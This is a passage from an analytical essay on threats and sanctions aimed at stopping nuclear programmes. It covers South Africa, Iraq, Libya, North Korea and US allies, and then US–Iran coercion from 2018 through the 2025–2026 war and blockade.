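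Both American surveys also concerned waters or islands far from the United States, so respondents did not have to imagine that complying might lead to the end of their own state. A greater danger might make people more determined to resist, or it might frighten them enough to overcome their anger. These experiments did not test which.

Wargames are closer to the way governments decide. Officials or officers play the two sides in an invented crisis, argue among themselves, and see how the other team responds to each move. Their choices still carry no real danger, and the umpires who decide what happens next may be influenced by their own beliefs about whether threats work. Running enough games to measure the effect of a threat is also hard. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 40 and 64 percent, researchers would need about 65 target teams that receive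 the threat and 65 that do not. With five people on each team, that is 650 participants, not counting those who play the coercer. A single game is more useful for revealing responses that the organisers had not thought of, such as the target attacking first.

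## Threats against nuclear programmes, 1970s to 2015

A government often wants nuclear weapons because it fears the state that is telling it to stop. After American aircraft bombed one of Muammar Qaddafi's homes in 1986, he said that missiles able to reach New York would make the United States think twice about attacking again. Disarming would leave such a government weaker against an enemy, so its loss from complying, V, is large. It also has good reason to worry about q, the chance that a much stronger coercer will punish it even if it complies. If Miller is right about sanctions, the governments that were easiest to frighten never started a programme.

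Pauly nevertheless finds that threats have worked unusually well against nuclear programmes. He counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force over a nuclear programme, and the target conceded something in fifteen, or 71 percent. That is about twice the average rate for coercion in general. But he counts any nuclear concession, including a cancelled purchase or a temporary halt. The results are less encouraging when his cases are sorted by what happened to the concession afterwards.

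| Result | Attempts | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| No concession | 6 | Israel (twice), Iraq (under Israeli pressure), Pakistan, North Korea after 2003, Iran after 2018 |
| Concession that did not last | 5 | Taiwan (1976–81), South Africa (1977), North Korea (1994–2003), Iran (2003–05 and 2015–18) |
| Lasting concession by a state under American protection | 3 | West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan (from 1988) |
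| Lasting concession by a state that inherited Soviet warheads | 3 | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Other lasting concessions | 4 | South Africa (from 1989), Algeria, Iraq (from 1991), Libya |

Ten of the twenty-one attempts produced a lasting concession. Of the four cases in the bottom row, Algeria and Libya are better evidence about the effect of threats than South Africa, which disarmed mainly for domestic reasons, or Iraq, which had just lost a war.

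Pauly studies South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He chose states that were not allies of the coercer, had a serious weapons programme, came under pressure, complied at some point, and left enough evidence of what their leaders were thinking. He then compares each government with itself at earlier moments to see what had changed when it gave in. This is a sensible way to study timing, but it leaves out states such as Pakistan that never conceded. The United States was a main coercer in all four cases. The evidence is also uneven, since Saddam Hussein taped his meetings, while most of what we know about the Libyan talks comes from American and British participants. Pauly also knew how each case ended when he rated the credibility of its threats and assurances as low, medium or high.

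### South Africa

The main demand on South Africa was that it join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members forgo nuclear weapons, and open all its nuclear plants to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1975 and 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and refused to refund what Pretoria had already paid.

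In August 1977 the Soviet Union told President Carter that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador warned South Africa of the most serious consequences for relations, France threatened to withhold fuel for a power station, and the United States offered to show the South Africans its photographs. Prime Minister Vorster called off the test. Carter had written on a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face, as long as there was no test. The demand was narrow and the Americans could prove the allegation, so South Africa gave up little by agreeing.

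The larger demand failed, and South Africa went on to build six bombs. Its embassy in Washington had reported that American hostility to white rule would continue regardless of the nuclear dispute, and officials had concluded that joining the NPT would not end sanctions while apartheid continued. Andre Buys, who worked on the weapons programme, later described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

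By September 1985 sanctions were hurting, and senior ministers met to review the programme. They dropped plans to produce plutonium but kept the target of seven weapons. The following year Congress passed a sanctions law over President Reagan's veto, which included the ban on nuclear trade among its measures against apartheid. When the foreign minister, Pik Botha, hinted that South Africa might join the NPT with reservations, an American envoy told him that wider relief would depend on political reform.

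Pauly blames the entangled demands for these refusals, and the documents support him, but an earlier meeting, in 1981, suggests that the demands were only part of the problem. Reagan told Botha then that he was not insisting on majority rule. Botha still refused to sign the NPT, because signing would end speculation about a South African bomb, and he thought that speculation deterred enemies. Reagan then eased the nuclear demand as well, so we cannot tell what Pretoria would have done under firm pressure on that issue alone. South African troops were fighting in Angola at the time against forces backed by Cuba and the Soviet Union, and V was probably high enough to make agreement difficult even with a credible promise of relief.

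President de Klerk took office in September 1989 and decided to end both apartheid and the weapons programme. Cuba had by then agreed to withdraw from Angola, and de Klerk's government did not want to leave the bombs to a Black-majority successor. On 10 July 1991, the day South Africa completed its accession to the NPT, President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions that Congress had imposed. De Klerk admitted to the bombs only in 1993, after dismantling them. His officials had feared that a confession would bring the kind of treatment Iraq was then receiving. The inspectors helped by concentrating on whether all the uranium was accounted for, without asking about its purpose.

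### Iraq

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 without first making a public threat. Saddam responded by moving the programme into secret facilities and giving it more resources. By 1990 Iraq was close to enriching uranium on a large scale, but the war over Kuwait wrecked much of the equipment.

In April 1991 the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Refusal would void the ceasefire, and sanctions would stay until inspectors were satisfied. Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war. Saddam first ordered work on enrichment to resume, then changed his mind and had the weapons secretly destroyed. He declared only what he thought the inspectors already knew.

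Further admissions followed the same pattern. Iraq acknowledged a planned enrichment plant after inspectors produced evidence of it. At the Al-Atheer weapons research site, Saddam let inspectors demolish eight buildings rather than explain what the buildings were for. In August 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Within days Iraqi security officials had listed what he knew. The regime then packed documents into a henhouse on Kamil's farm and steered inspectors there so that it could blame him for hiding the documents.

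The new disclosures were largely genuine, but they made matters worse for Iraq. Inspectors learned that it had put biological agents into missile warheads, which they had not suspected, and concluded that it must be hiding more. Iraq would have behaved in much the same way whether or not it was still concealing weapons. By destroying weapons and records in secret, Saddam had also lost the best proof that he had complied. Pauly advises coercers to share what they know, and the Iraqi case supports the claim that this produces admissions. But if a target admits only what the coercer can already prove, its admissions are no evidence that it has disclosed everything.

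Iraq also lost hope that sanctions would end. In 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to try to force the Security Council to lift the sanctions, but backed down when the United States resisted. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and American and British air strikes followed in December. By then q was so high that even a threat he believed gave him little reason to comply.

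Pauly has a harder time explaining why Saddam resumed cooperating in 2002. With an American invasion looming, Saddam readmitted inspectors although he had less reason than ever to trust Washington. Pauly acknowledges that his theory fails this test, but notes that Saddam had no programme left to give up. Readmitting inspectors therefore required little of Iraq, and even a small chance of avoiding the invasion may have been enough to persuade him.

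### Libya

Libya is the strongest success among the hostile states. The United States had been pressing Qaddafi since the early 1980s over terrorism as well as weapons. From 1986 he had reason to think Washington wanted to remove him, which left nothing to bargain over. The 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, strengthened that aim, and the UN later imposed its own sanctions over the attack. In 1998 the United States and Britain agreed that the UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects, while the American sanctions would depend on its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999 and the UN suspended its sanctions. Progress on Lockerbie also allowed Washington to drop its aim of removing Qaddafi.

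Talks about weapons moved slowly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 Qaddafi offered to help fight terrorism, but he also paid at least $100 million for a uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market. Early in 2003 his son Seif approached British intelligence about a deal, and secret negotiations began in March. Qaddafi feared a trap. When he met the American and British negotiators in September, he angrily denied having a nuclear weapons programme.

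In October American and British agents stopped a ship bound for Libya and removed five containers of parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They told Libya about the seizure but kept it out of the news. Within two weeks Libya let in a technical team, though its officials still claimed to want only nuclear power. In November the negotiators presented a recording of Khan discussing the programme with its Libyan head, along with a friendly letter from President George W. Bush. During a second visit, which ended on 12 December, the Libyans handed over designs for a warhead.

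The two governments also kept the talks secret from likely opponents of a deal, including Israel and John Bolton, a hard-line senior State Department official. When American troops captured Saddam in mid-December, Qaddafi wanted to postpone the announcement. Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned him and promised that the United States and Britain would respond well if he was open about the weapons and gave them up. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

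During the 2004 election campaign, Vice President Cheney presented Libya's agreement to give up its nuclear programme as a result of the Iraq war, stressing that it came five days after Saddam's capture. But the Libyans had shown their most secret designs before the capture, and the capture nearly stopped the deal. Seif's approach also came before the invasion, although the United States was already massing troops around Iraq, so fear could well have prompted it. Libya had explored a deal as early as 1992, before any such danger, which suggests that fear of invasion added urgency to an existing wish to settle.

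Sanctions help to explain that wish. Libya was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. But these problems had built up over many years, so they cannot explain why Qaddafi gave in when he did. The main inducement, normal relations with the West, cannot explain the timing either, because it was attractive long before 2003.

Washington also had to ask less of Libya. In *Coercive Diplomacy*, Crystal applies a framework by the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, which requires a coercer's demands to be in proportion to its means. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly demanded policy change but wanted regime change, which it could not achieve with the limited pressure it was willing to apply. Pauly agrees that this mismatch, rather than a lack of assurance, explains Libya's defiance until 1998. Jentleson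 and Whytock also look at the elites around a ruler, who may shield him from outside pressure or pass it on, depending on whether a deal would benefit them. By the 1990s Libya's economy was stagnant and Qaddafi was letting advisers explore ways to open it up.

The private assurances best explain the last few months, when each disclosure of what the coercers knew led to a Libyan concession. Seif later said that the discreet handling of the seizure convinced his father that the other side was sincere. But he said so when Libya wanted good relations with the West, and Pauly admits that there is less direct evidence of how Tripoli read these signals than of the effort put into sending them. The seizure also showed Qaddafi that Western agents had penetrated his supply network and could stop further deliveries. In the compliance condition, that raises d, the chance of losing the programme anyway,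 and reduces the fear of what a confession would reveal. He may have given up partly because he no longer expected to succeed.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Pauly credits Iran's concessions in 2003 to the invasion of Iraq. He accepts that they largely contradict his theory, because they came without any real effort to reassure Tehran. Iran then negotiated with France, Germany and Britain and suspended enrichment, but the arrangement broke down in 2005.

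From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions when it refused. American and European measures in 2011 and 2012 went much further, cutting into Iran's oil sales and shutting many of its banks out of the system banks use to exchange payment messages. Israel openly discussed air strikes. Iran kept adding centrifuges, from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

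American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2012, and in 2013 the Americans indicated that they could accept some enrichment on Iranian soil. That June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China reached an interim deal in November 2013 and the full agreement in July 2015. Iran would run about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant for ten years. For fifteen years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, all far below weapons grade. Inspectors would monitor compliance, and sanctions relief would begin once they had confirmed the first steps.

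Pauly argues that the coercers had learned to make their assurances believable. The Obama administration negotiated only about the nuclear programme, leaving aside Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran insisted on a list of which sanctions counted as nuclear, so that it would know what relief to expect. A law passed in May 2015 let Congress review the agreement but limited how it could intervene. American officials also publicly discouraged an Israeli strike. The IAEA already knew a good deal about Iran's past weapons work, so Iran could answer the agency's questions without revealing much that was new. Documents that Israel stole from an Iranian archive in 2018 make it possible to compare the agency's reports with what Iran had been hiding.

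Pauly also points out that Iran began to negotiate seriously only after an Israeli attack had become less likely, which counts against the view that a growing military threat produced the deal. But the United States could still have attacked, and the economic punishment had just reached its peak, so the total expected punishment had not necessarily fallen. Fear left over from the 2003 invasion of Iraq cannot explain the timing, because Iran rebuilt and expanded its programme over the following decade.

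The case that sanctions moved Iran is stronger. Its oil exports fell by about half and its currency lost much of its value shortly before the breakthrough, and Rouhani won office by promising relief. But Iran had refused to stop enriching under every earlier round of sanctions, and in 2015 it agreed only to a limit. The coercers had dropped their demand for no enrichment at all. This probably mattered at least as much as their assurances, because it lowered V by letting Iran keep its scientists, most of its buildings and a working enrichment industry.

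The effects of smaller demands and better assurances are difficult to separate because the same step often provided both. Leaving Iran's missiles and its allies abroad out of the talks reduced what Iran had to give up, and also made a quarrel about missiles less likely to hold up sanctions relief under a nuclear deal. A coercer planning a negotiation can use this step without knowing which effect is larger. That question matters more for the dispute between theories, and the Iranian case does not settle it.

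### North Korea and the American allies

Coercion of North Korea partly succeeded at first but ended in failure. In 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the NPT, and in 1994 the Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon. That October the North agreed to freeze the complex in return for fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making weapons, and a promise of better relations. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

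Later talks among six countries led North Korea to shut down the Yongbyon reactor in 2007 and blow up the cooling tower the next year, but it restarted the reactor in 2013. Pauly records no concession for this period. Threats of force had less influence on North Korea than on Libya because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. China also did not want its neighbour to collapse and kept trading with it, which limited the effect of sanctions. The earlier freeze held back plutonium production for eight years. After that, the two sides disagreed about who had broken the bargain first, and North Korea was soon demanding security guarantees in exchange for a weapon it had already built.

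Threats worked better when the coercer was also the target's protector. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn a division from the country. American officials warned that the whole security relationship was at risk and that South Korea might not receive loans for a power reactor. In January 1976 Seoul cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. Pauly dates the lasting concession to 1981, under a successor who had taken power after Park's assassination and needed American support.

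Taiwan gave in to American pressure twice. In 1976 it promised to stop work on extracting plutonium, but it later resumed in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington used what he knew to demand the closure of a research reactor, and Taiwan complied.

A protector can carry out a threat to abandon an ally without attacking anyone. It only has to stop helping, which would leave South Korea facing the North, or Taiwan facing China, with much less support. Its promise to keep protecting an ally that complies is also easier to believe, because it has its own reasons for keeping the alliance and has already been defending the ally. While the protection lasts, the ally has less need of a bomb. But threatening to leave can remind the ally why it wanted one. American troop withdrawals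 had helped to start the South Korean programme.

Protecting a target gives a coercer little influence if the coercer needs the target too much to withdraw its support. During the 1980s the United States relied on Pakistan to supply the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet army. It kept providing aid while Pakistan moved towards a bomb, and cut the aid off only in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

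### When the threat of preventive war works

In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that to get nuclear weapons, a state needs both a reason to want them and an opportunity to build them. A weak, unprotected state that faces a strong enemy has the most to gain from the bomb, but it is often among the least able to build one because the enemy can attack before the weapons are ready.

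Their earlier article *Known Unknowns* (2014) works out when a threat of preventive war will stop a nuclear programme. Suppose a rival's bomb would do the coercer 40 units of harm by reducing its power, and a preventive war would do it 25. The coercer would rather fight than live with the bomb. If the coercer is certain to notice the programme in time, the rival knows it will be attacked and never starts. If the war would do the coercer 60 units of harm instead, it will not fight, and the rival can build the bomb openly. North Korea's artillery put it closer to this second situation.

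War becomes possible when the coercer cannot tell whether its rival is building a bomb. Suppose the rival would gain 30 from a finished bomb and lose 100 in a war. It then benefits on average from starting a secret programme as long as the chance of being attacked is below 30/130, or about 23 percent. A coercer that sees only ambiguous signs has to attack on suspicion some of the time, or the rival will start a programme. Some of those attacks will hit a country that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro interpret the 2003 invasion of Iraq in this way.

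This argument gives another reason to doubt assurances. A coercer that cannot tell whether a target has stopped may attack one that has, so q stays above zero even when the coercer is sincere and has only one demand. Better inspection lowers q by helping an innocent target prove its innocence, and raises p by making a secret programme more likely to draw an attack. It therefore strengthens both the threat and the promise, which more bombers cannot do. Inspections in Iraq failed to reassure Washington partly because Saddam had destroyed the evidence.

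Debs and Monteiro also explain why threats to abandon an ally work on some allies and not on others. A powerful protector shields its ally from preventive attack, which gives the ally an opportunity to build a bomb. A weak ally, such as South Korea or Taiwan, would lose that shield if the protector left, so it fears the threat. An ally that can defend itself has less to fear, and the protector may have to offer it more protection instead.

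The theory is less useful for explaining South Africa, which built its bombs without facing a serious threat of preventive war, or why Libya gave in when it did. Libya was weak, and after 1986 it had little reason to count on Soviet protection. Yet it kept its programme going for another seventeen years, mostly by hiding it. Debs and Monteiro can account for the hiding, but explaining why Libya gave in also requires knowing what Qaddafi expected to happen to him afterwards.

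### After Qaddafi's fall

Britain had gone beyond spoken assurances to Libya, undertaking in a letter signed with Tripoli in 2006 not to use force against Libya's territory or political independence. Five years later, British and American aircraft were helping the rebels who overthrew Qaddafi. According to the memoirs Pauly consulted, President Obama's senior advisers argued about protecting civilians and supporting democracy, and none of them seems to have raised the bargain of 2003. A few junior staff members warned that attacking Libya might persuade countries like Iran that they needed a bomb. The United States forgot its earlier promise rather than deliberately breaking it, which gives later targets reason to fear that even a sincere assurance could be forgotten within a decade.

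In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's nuclear deal as a trick to disarm the country before attacking it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Qaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to give in. North Korea had already tested its first bomb in 2006, so Qaddafi's fate cannot explain why it built nuclear weapons, but may have made it less willing to give them up.

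Iran signed its agreement less than four years after rebels killed Qaddafi. Pauly argues in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* that other forms of assurance can overcome a coercer's reputation for breaking promises. The terms of Iran's agreement probably helped as well. Libya had shipped out everything it bought from Khan by September 2004 and had nothing left to bargain with in 2011. Iran stored most of the centrifuges it took out of service, kept others running and retained the people who knew how to build more, so it could expand enrichment again if the United States broke the agreement.

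## Pressure on Iran since 2018

In May 2018, less than three years after the nuclear deal with Iran was reached, President Trump withdrew from it and restored American sanctions under a policy called "maximum pressure". The other signatories did little to make up for the lost trade, and Iran stepped up its enrichment, according to the policy analysis *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in February 2021 Iran also stopped letting inspectors into the workshops where it made centrifuges. President Biden tried to revive the agreement and failed.

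Pauly counts this period as an attempt at coercion that won no concession. Iran was complying with the agreement's limits when the United States reimposed sanctions, so its leaders had already experienced punishment despite compliance, the outcome whose probability is q.

The IAEA estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The 2015 agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, a short technical step from 60. PBS reports that the stock could supply as many as ten bombs if enriched to that level.

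### From the June 2025 strikes to the stalemate

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran answered the American strikes with a single missile attack on an American-operated air base in Qatar. On 2 July it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in September on how inspections could restart. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board asked for an account of its enriched uranium.

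American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and damaging military and nuclear sites. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas exports. Oil rose from $60–70 a barrel to peaks near $140.

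Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that declared the war over and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

The truce lasted barely two weeks. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back. Trump declared the ceasefire over in early July, and the blockade resumed on 14 July. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. By late August, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), Trump had lost interest in reviving the memorandum on its original terms and preferred economic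 pressure.

Indirect talks at the United Nations in September produced no breakthrough. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) describes a draft interim agreement that Qatar gave both sides in November. Under the draft, the United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen assets, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement it had made with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. The United States objects to that arrangement.

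In early December Iran and the United States had no direct talks planned. The Times of Israel's *Vance meets Gulf officials to open communication channels with Tehran* reports that Iran wanted the sanctions lifted and the blockade ended before any meeting, and that American officials refused to make concessions just to secure a meeting. On 5 December Araghchi said the June memorandum was still available as a basis for negotiation, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, Iranian state media quoted the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy as saying the strait remained closed.

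### What force destroyed and what threats obtained

The strikes of June 2025 hit seven declared sites that had held nuclear material, including three enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped enrichment. In March 2026 Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant, and satellite images showed severe damage there. Brute force produced these results, and they do not show that Iran chose to give anything up.

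Force did not secure Iran's enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association thinks the stock enriched to 60 percent probably survived the June 2025 strikes. Iran had kept such material in tunnels at Isfahan, and in early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in satellite images. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) gives Isfahan as the likely location of most of the stock. But Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reports that European and Western officials cite intelligence that a "significant portion" is probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. Both accounts can be true only if Iran has divided the stock.

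Inspectors cannot determine whether Iran has diverted nuclear material, because Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025. They have also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran has declared and says was attacked too. Grossi wrote in November 2026 that the agency could not rule out diversion, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

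The table sets the main American demands beside what Iran had conceded by early December 2026.

| Issue | American demand | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Never build or acquire one | Repeated an existing promise |
| Enrichment | At first a permanent ban; in June Trump suggested a 15-year suspension | Open to a shorter suspension, but has not agreed to one |
| 60 percent uranium | Dilute it and send it out of the country | Accepted dilution inside Iran as a minimum, but has not begun it; refuses to send the uranium abroad |
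| Inspections | Verifiable nuclear commitments from the start of talks | No access to the bombed sites |
| Strait of Hormuz | Reopen it | Agreed in June, then restricted shipping again |
| Missiles and armed groups abroad | Limit the missiles and end support for the groups | No concession; the memorandum set no limits on either |

The United States conceded a good deal in June. According to the text in Axios' *READ* (2026), it promised to end the blockade within 30 days, allow Iran to sell oil and make its frozen funds available. It also promised to develop a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, and to end all sanctions on a schedule set by the final agreement. Negotiations on the nuclear programme would start only after both sides had begun carrying out the provisions on the fighting, the blockade, the strait, oil sales and frozen funds.

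In return, Iran agreed to reopen the strait, which had been open before the war, and to leave its nuclear programme as it was. Its most useful nuclear concession was agreeing in principle to dilute the uranium, which would then need much more enrichment before Iran could use it in a bomb. But the two sides left the procedure to the final agreement, which they never reached. Pauly counts partial concessions and might call the June memorandum a small success, but by Haun's rule it is a failure because Washington did not achieve its core objectives.

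Araghchi still calls keeping the uranium in Iran a red line, though he thinks a "fair solution" is possible, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). Iranian officials have mentioned diluting the uranium under IAEA supervision. But Iran could enrich it again if it rebuilt its plants, which is a problem for Washington. If the uranium went abroad, Iran would lose the material and a bargaining chip, as Libya did when it shipped out its nuclear equipment.

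### Why Iran has not given way

Scholars and officials offer four main explanations: the demands were too large or kept changing, Iran did not trust the promises, its leaders could bear the punishment, and Iran could hurt the United States in return. Each corresponds to a different part of the compliance condition. The figures below are illustrative and leave out inducements, denial and the loss from conceding itself.

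| Situation | p | q | C | V | (p − q)C | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 80 | complies |
| The demands grow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 80 | defies |
| The promises become less believable | 0.9 | 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 50 | defies |
| The leaders feel less of the harm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 70 | 60 | 56 | defies |
| Retaliation makes the coercer less likely to punish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 60 | 50 | defies |

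Any one of these changes is enough to turn compliance into defiance, so we cannot infer from Iran's refusal alone which of them mattered. The timing of events and the two governments' behaviour give some further evidence.

Yilma Makonnen's *Destruction is Not Strategy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) applies Schelling's ideas to the war and emphasizes unclear demands above all. American and Israeli leaders said at various times that they were fighting over nuclear weapons, missiles, armed groups, shipping and the regime's conduct. Iran could not know which concession would end the attacks. Israel was also applying pressure, with its own demands. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that the memorandum did not bind Israel and that Iran must give up its whole nuclear programme.

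This helps explain Iran's defiance in the spring better than the deadlock in the autumn. By November the main American demands were clear enough for mediators to draft terms around them, and Washington had accepted a memorandum that did not limit Iran's missiles. Iran still refused to discuss its nuclear programme first. A senior European official said that Washington was demanding more than Iran could accept, which suggests that by then the size of the demands mattered more than any confusion about them.

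The evidence of mistrust is stronger. The attack of February 2026 came two days after a round of negotiations. Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026) reports that Pezeshkian said in December that people who claimed to favour dialogue had attacked Iran three times during talks. The United States promised in the memorandum not to threaten force, but Trump threatened to resume the attacks if the two sides failed to reach a final deal. Davenport calls this threat an apparent violation of the ceasefire.

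Inspections are themselves dangerous for Iran, because its enemies might learn where to bomb if inspectors found the uranium. Iranian officials accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and the State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran would hide the uranium if it planned to build a bomb, but the danger of attack might lead it to do so even without such a plan, so the concealment does not reveal its intentions.

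Iran's demand for relief before nuclear talks fits a government that doubts American promises, but a government that thought it was winning might demand the same thing. The United States also has reason for mistrust, since Iran restricted shipping again within days of signing the memorandum. If Washington lifted the blockade and released the money first, it would have less leverage to hold Iran to a later promise about the uranium.

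The argument that Iran can bear more pain is harder to test. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes an Iranian strategy of attrition, which aims to wear down opponents over time instead of winning on the battlefield. The regime has shifted much of the burden of sanctions onto ordinary Iranians and violently suppressed the protests of the previous winter. But inferring a high tolerance for pain from the fact that Iran has held out would be circular. Iran's red lines on enrichment, missiles and allied groups were much the same before the war, which is better evidence, though it shows more directly what Iran valued than how much it would endure.

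Yielding also harms individual Iranian leaders politically. Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, the speaker of parliament, suffered politically for his link to an earlier interim agreement, according to Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat who worked on nuclear negotiations with Iran. "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner," Eyre told Reuters, whose report Khaleej Times published. In the compliance condition, this harm is part of L, the loss from the act of conceding. European officials suggest Iran could make its concessions to the Gulf states instead of the United States, so that its leaders could present them as meeting regional demands.

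Makonnen adds that the attackers, by killing senior leaders, damaged the institutions that would have had to approve and enforce a bargain. The government could still make a decision in June, when Mojtaba Khamenei authorised the memorandum despite saying he held a "different view" of what it should contain. Its divisions may have deepened since. One European official says a hard core of Revolutionary Guards officers believe they have won and have no interest in negotiating.

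Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz best explains why the United States agreed to economic relief in 2026. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran left the strait open and the United States offered no comparable relief. In 2026 Iran closed the strait, and within four months Washington agreed to let it sell oil and use its frozen funds. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy says traffic has fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, which would be a drop of about 95 percent, though he has an interest in exaggerating it.

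Iran has also used the Gulf states' vulnerability to attack to protect itself. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council says that Iran hit the council's members with more than 7,000 missiles and drones during the war. Gulf governments warned Trump that renewed bombing could bring more attacks, and he held off, partly for that reason and partly because he had come to doubt that bombing would change the outcome. Makonnen argues that the opening strikes used up much of the coercers' leverage because they could credibly threaten little worse afterward. But the United States still had three aircraft carriers in the region in November, so fear of retaliation seems to have restrained it more than a lack of stronger threats.

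Iran let ships pass through the strait between 2018 and 2025, so its control of the strait cannot explain why it resisted pressure in those years. The size of the demands and mistrust after 2018 better explain its resistance. McCallion (2026), in *Time To Abandon Coercion As America's Default Strategy*, treats the war as the latest evidence that American military coercion is remarkably ineffective even against far weaker states. Iran is an unusual case on which to base so broad a claim, because few weak states can block a fifth of the world's oil trade.

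### Does the blockade need more time?

American officials argue that Iran has not yet felt the full effect of the blockade. One told Reuters that economic pressure was devastating the country so badly that Trump did not need major combat operations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told G7 ministers in November that the United States could keep up the pressure until Iran made concessions, instead of returning to war or accepting a weak deal.

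Some evidence supports this view. Iran's currency fell to record lows in July. Early in November the *New York Times* reported that Iranian officials were reviewing concrete nuclear proposals from the mediators, after months of refusing to discuss the programme before Washington met their conditions. The sanctions that preceded the 2015 agreement also took years to bring even an interim deal, and the present blockade was less than five months old in early December 2026. But the countries that imposed those sanctions had reduced their demands before that deal, so this does not show that waiting would have been enough.

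Eyre agrees that Iran cannot last indefinitely under the blockade, but he expects Iran to escalate, as Japan did in 1941, rather than concede. If he is right, pressure that is working economically could restart the war.

European officials are much more pessimistic about the military campaign. One, briefed by his country's intelligence agency, said the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended" by strengthening the most hardline figures and making the nuclear problem worse. Another said Iran now had every incentive to build a secret programme that could deter future American attacks.

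Both officials spoke anonymously, and nobody outside Iran can check what its leaders have decided. But the loss of inspections is well documented. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. Since the war began in February 2026, they have been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News.

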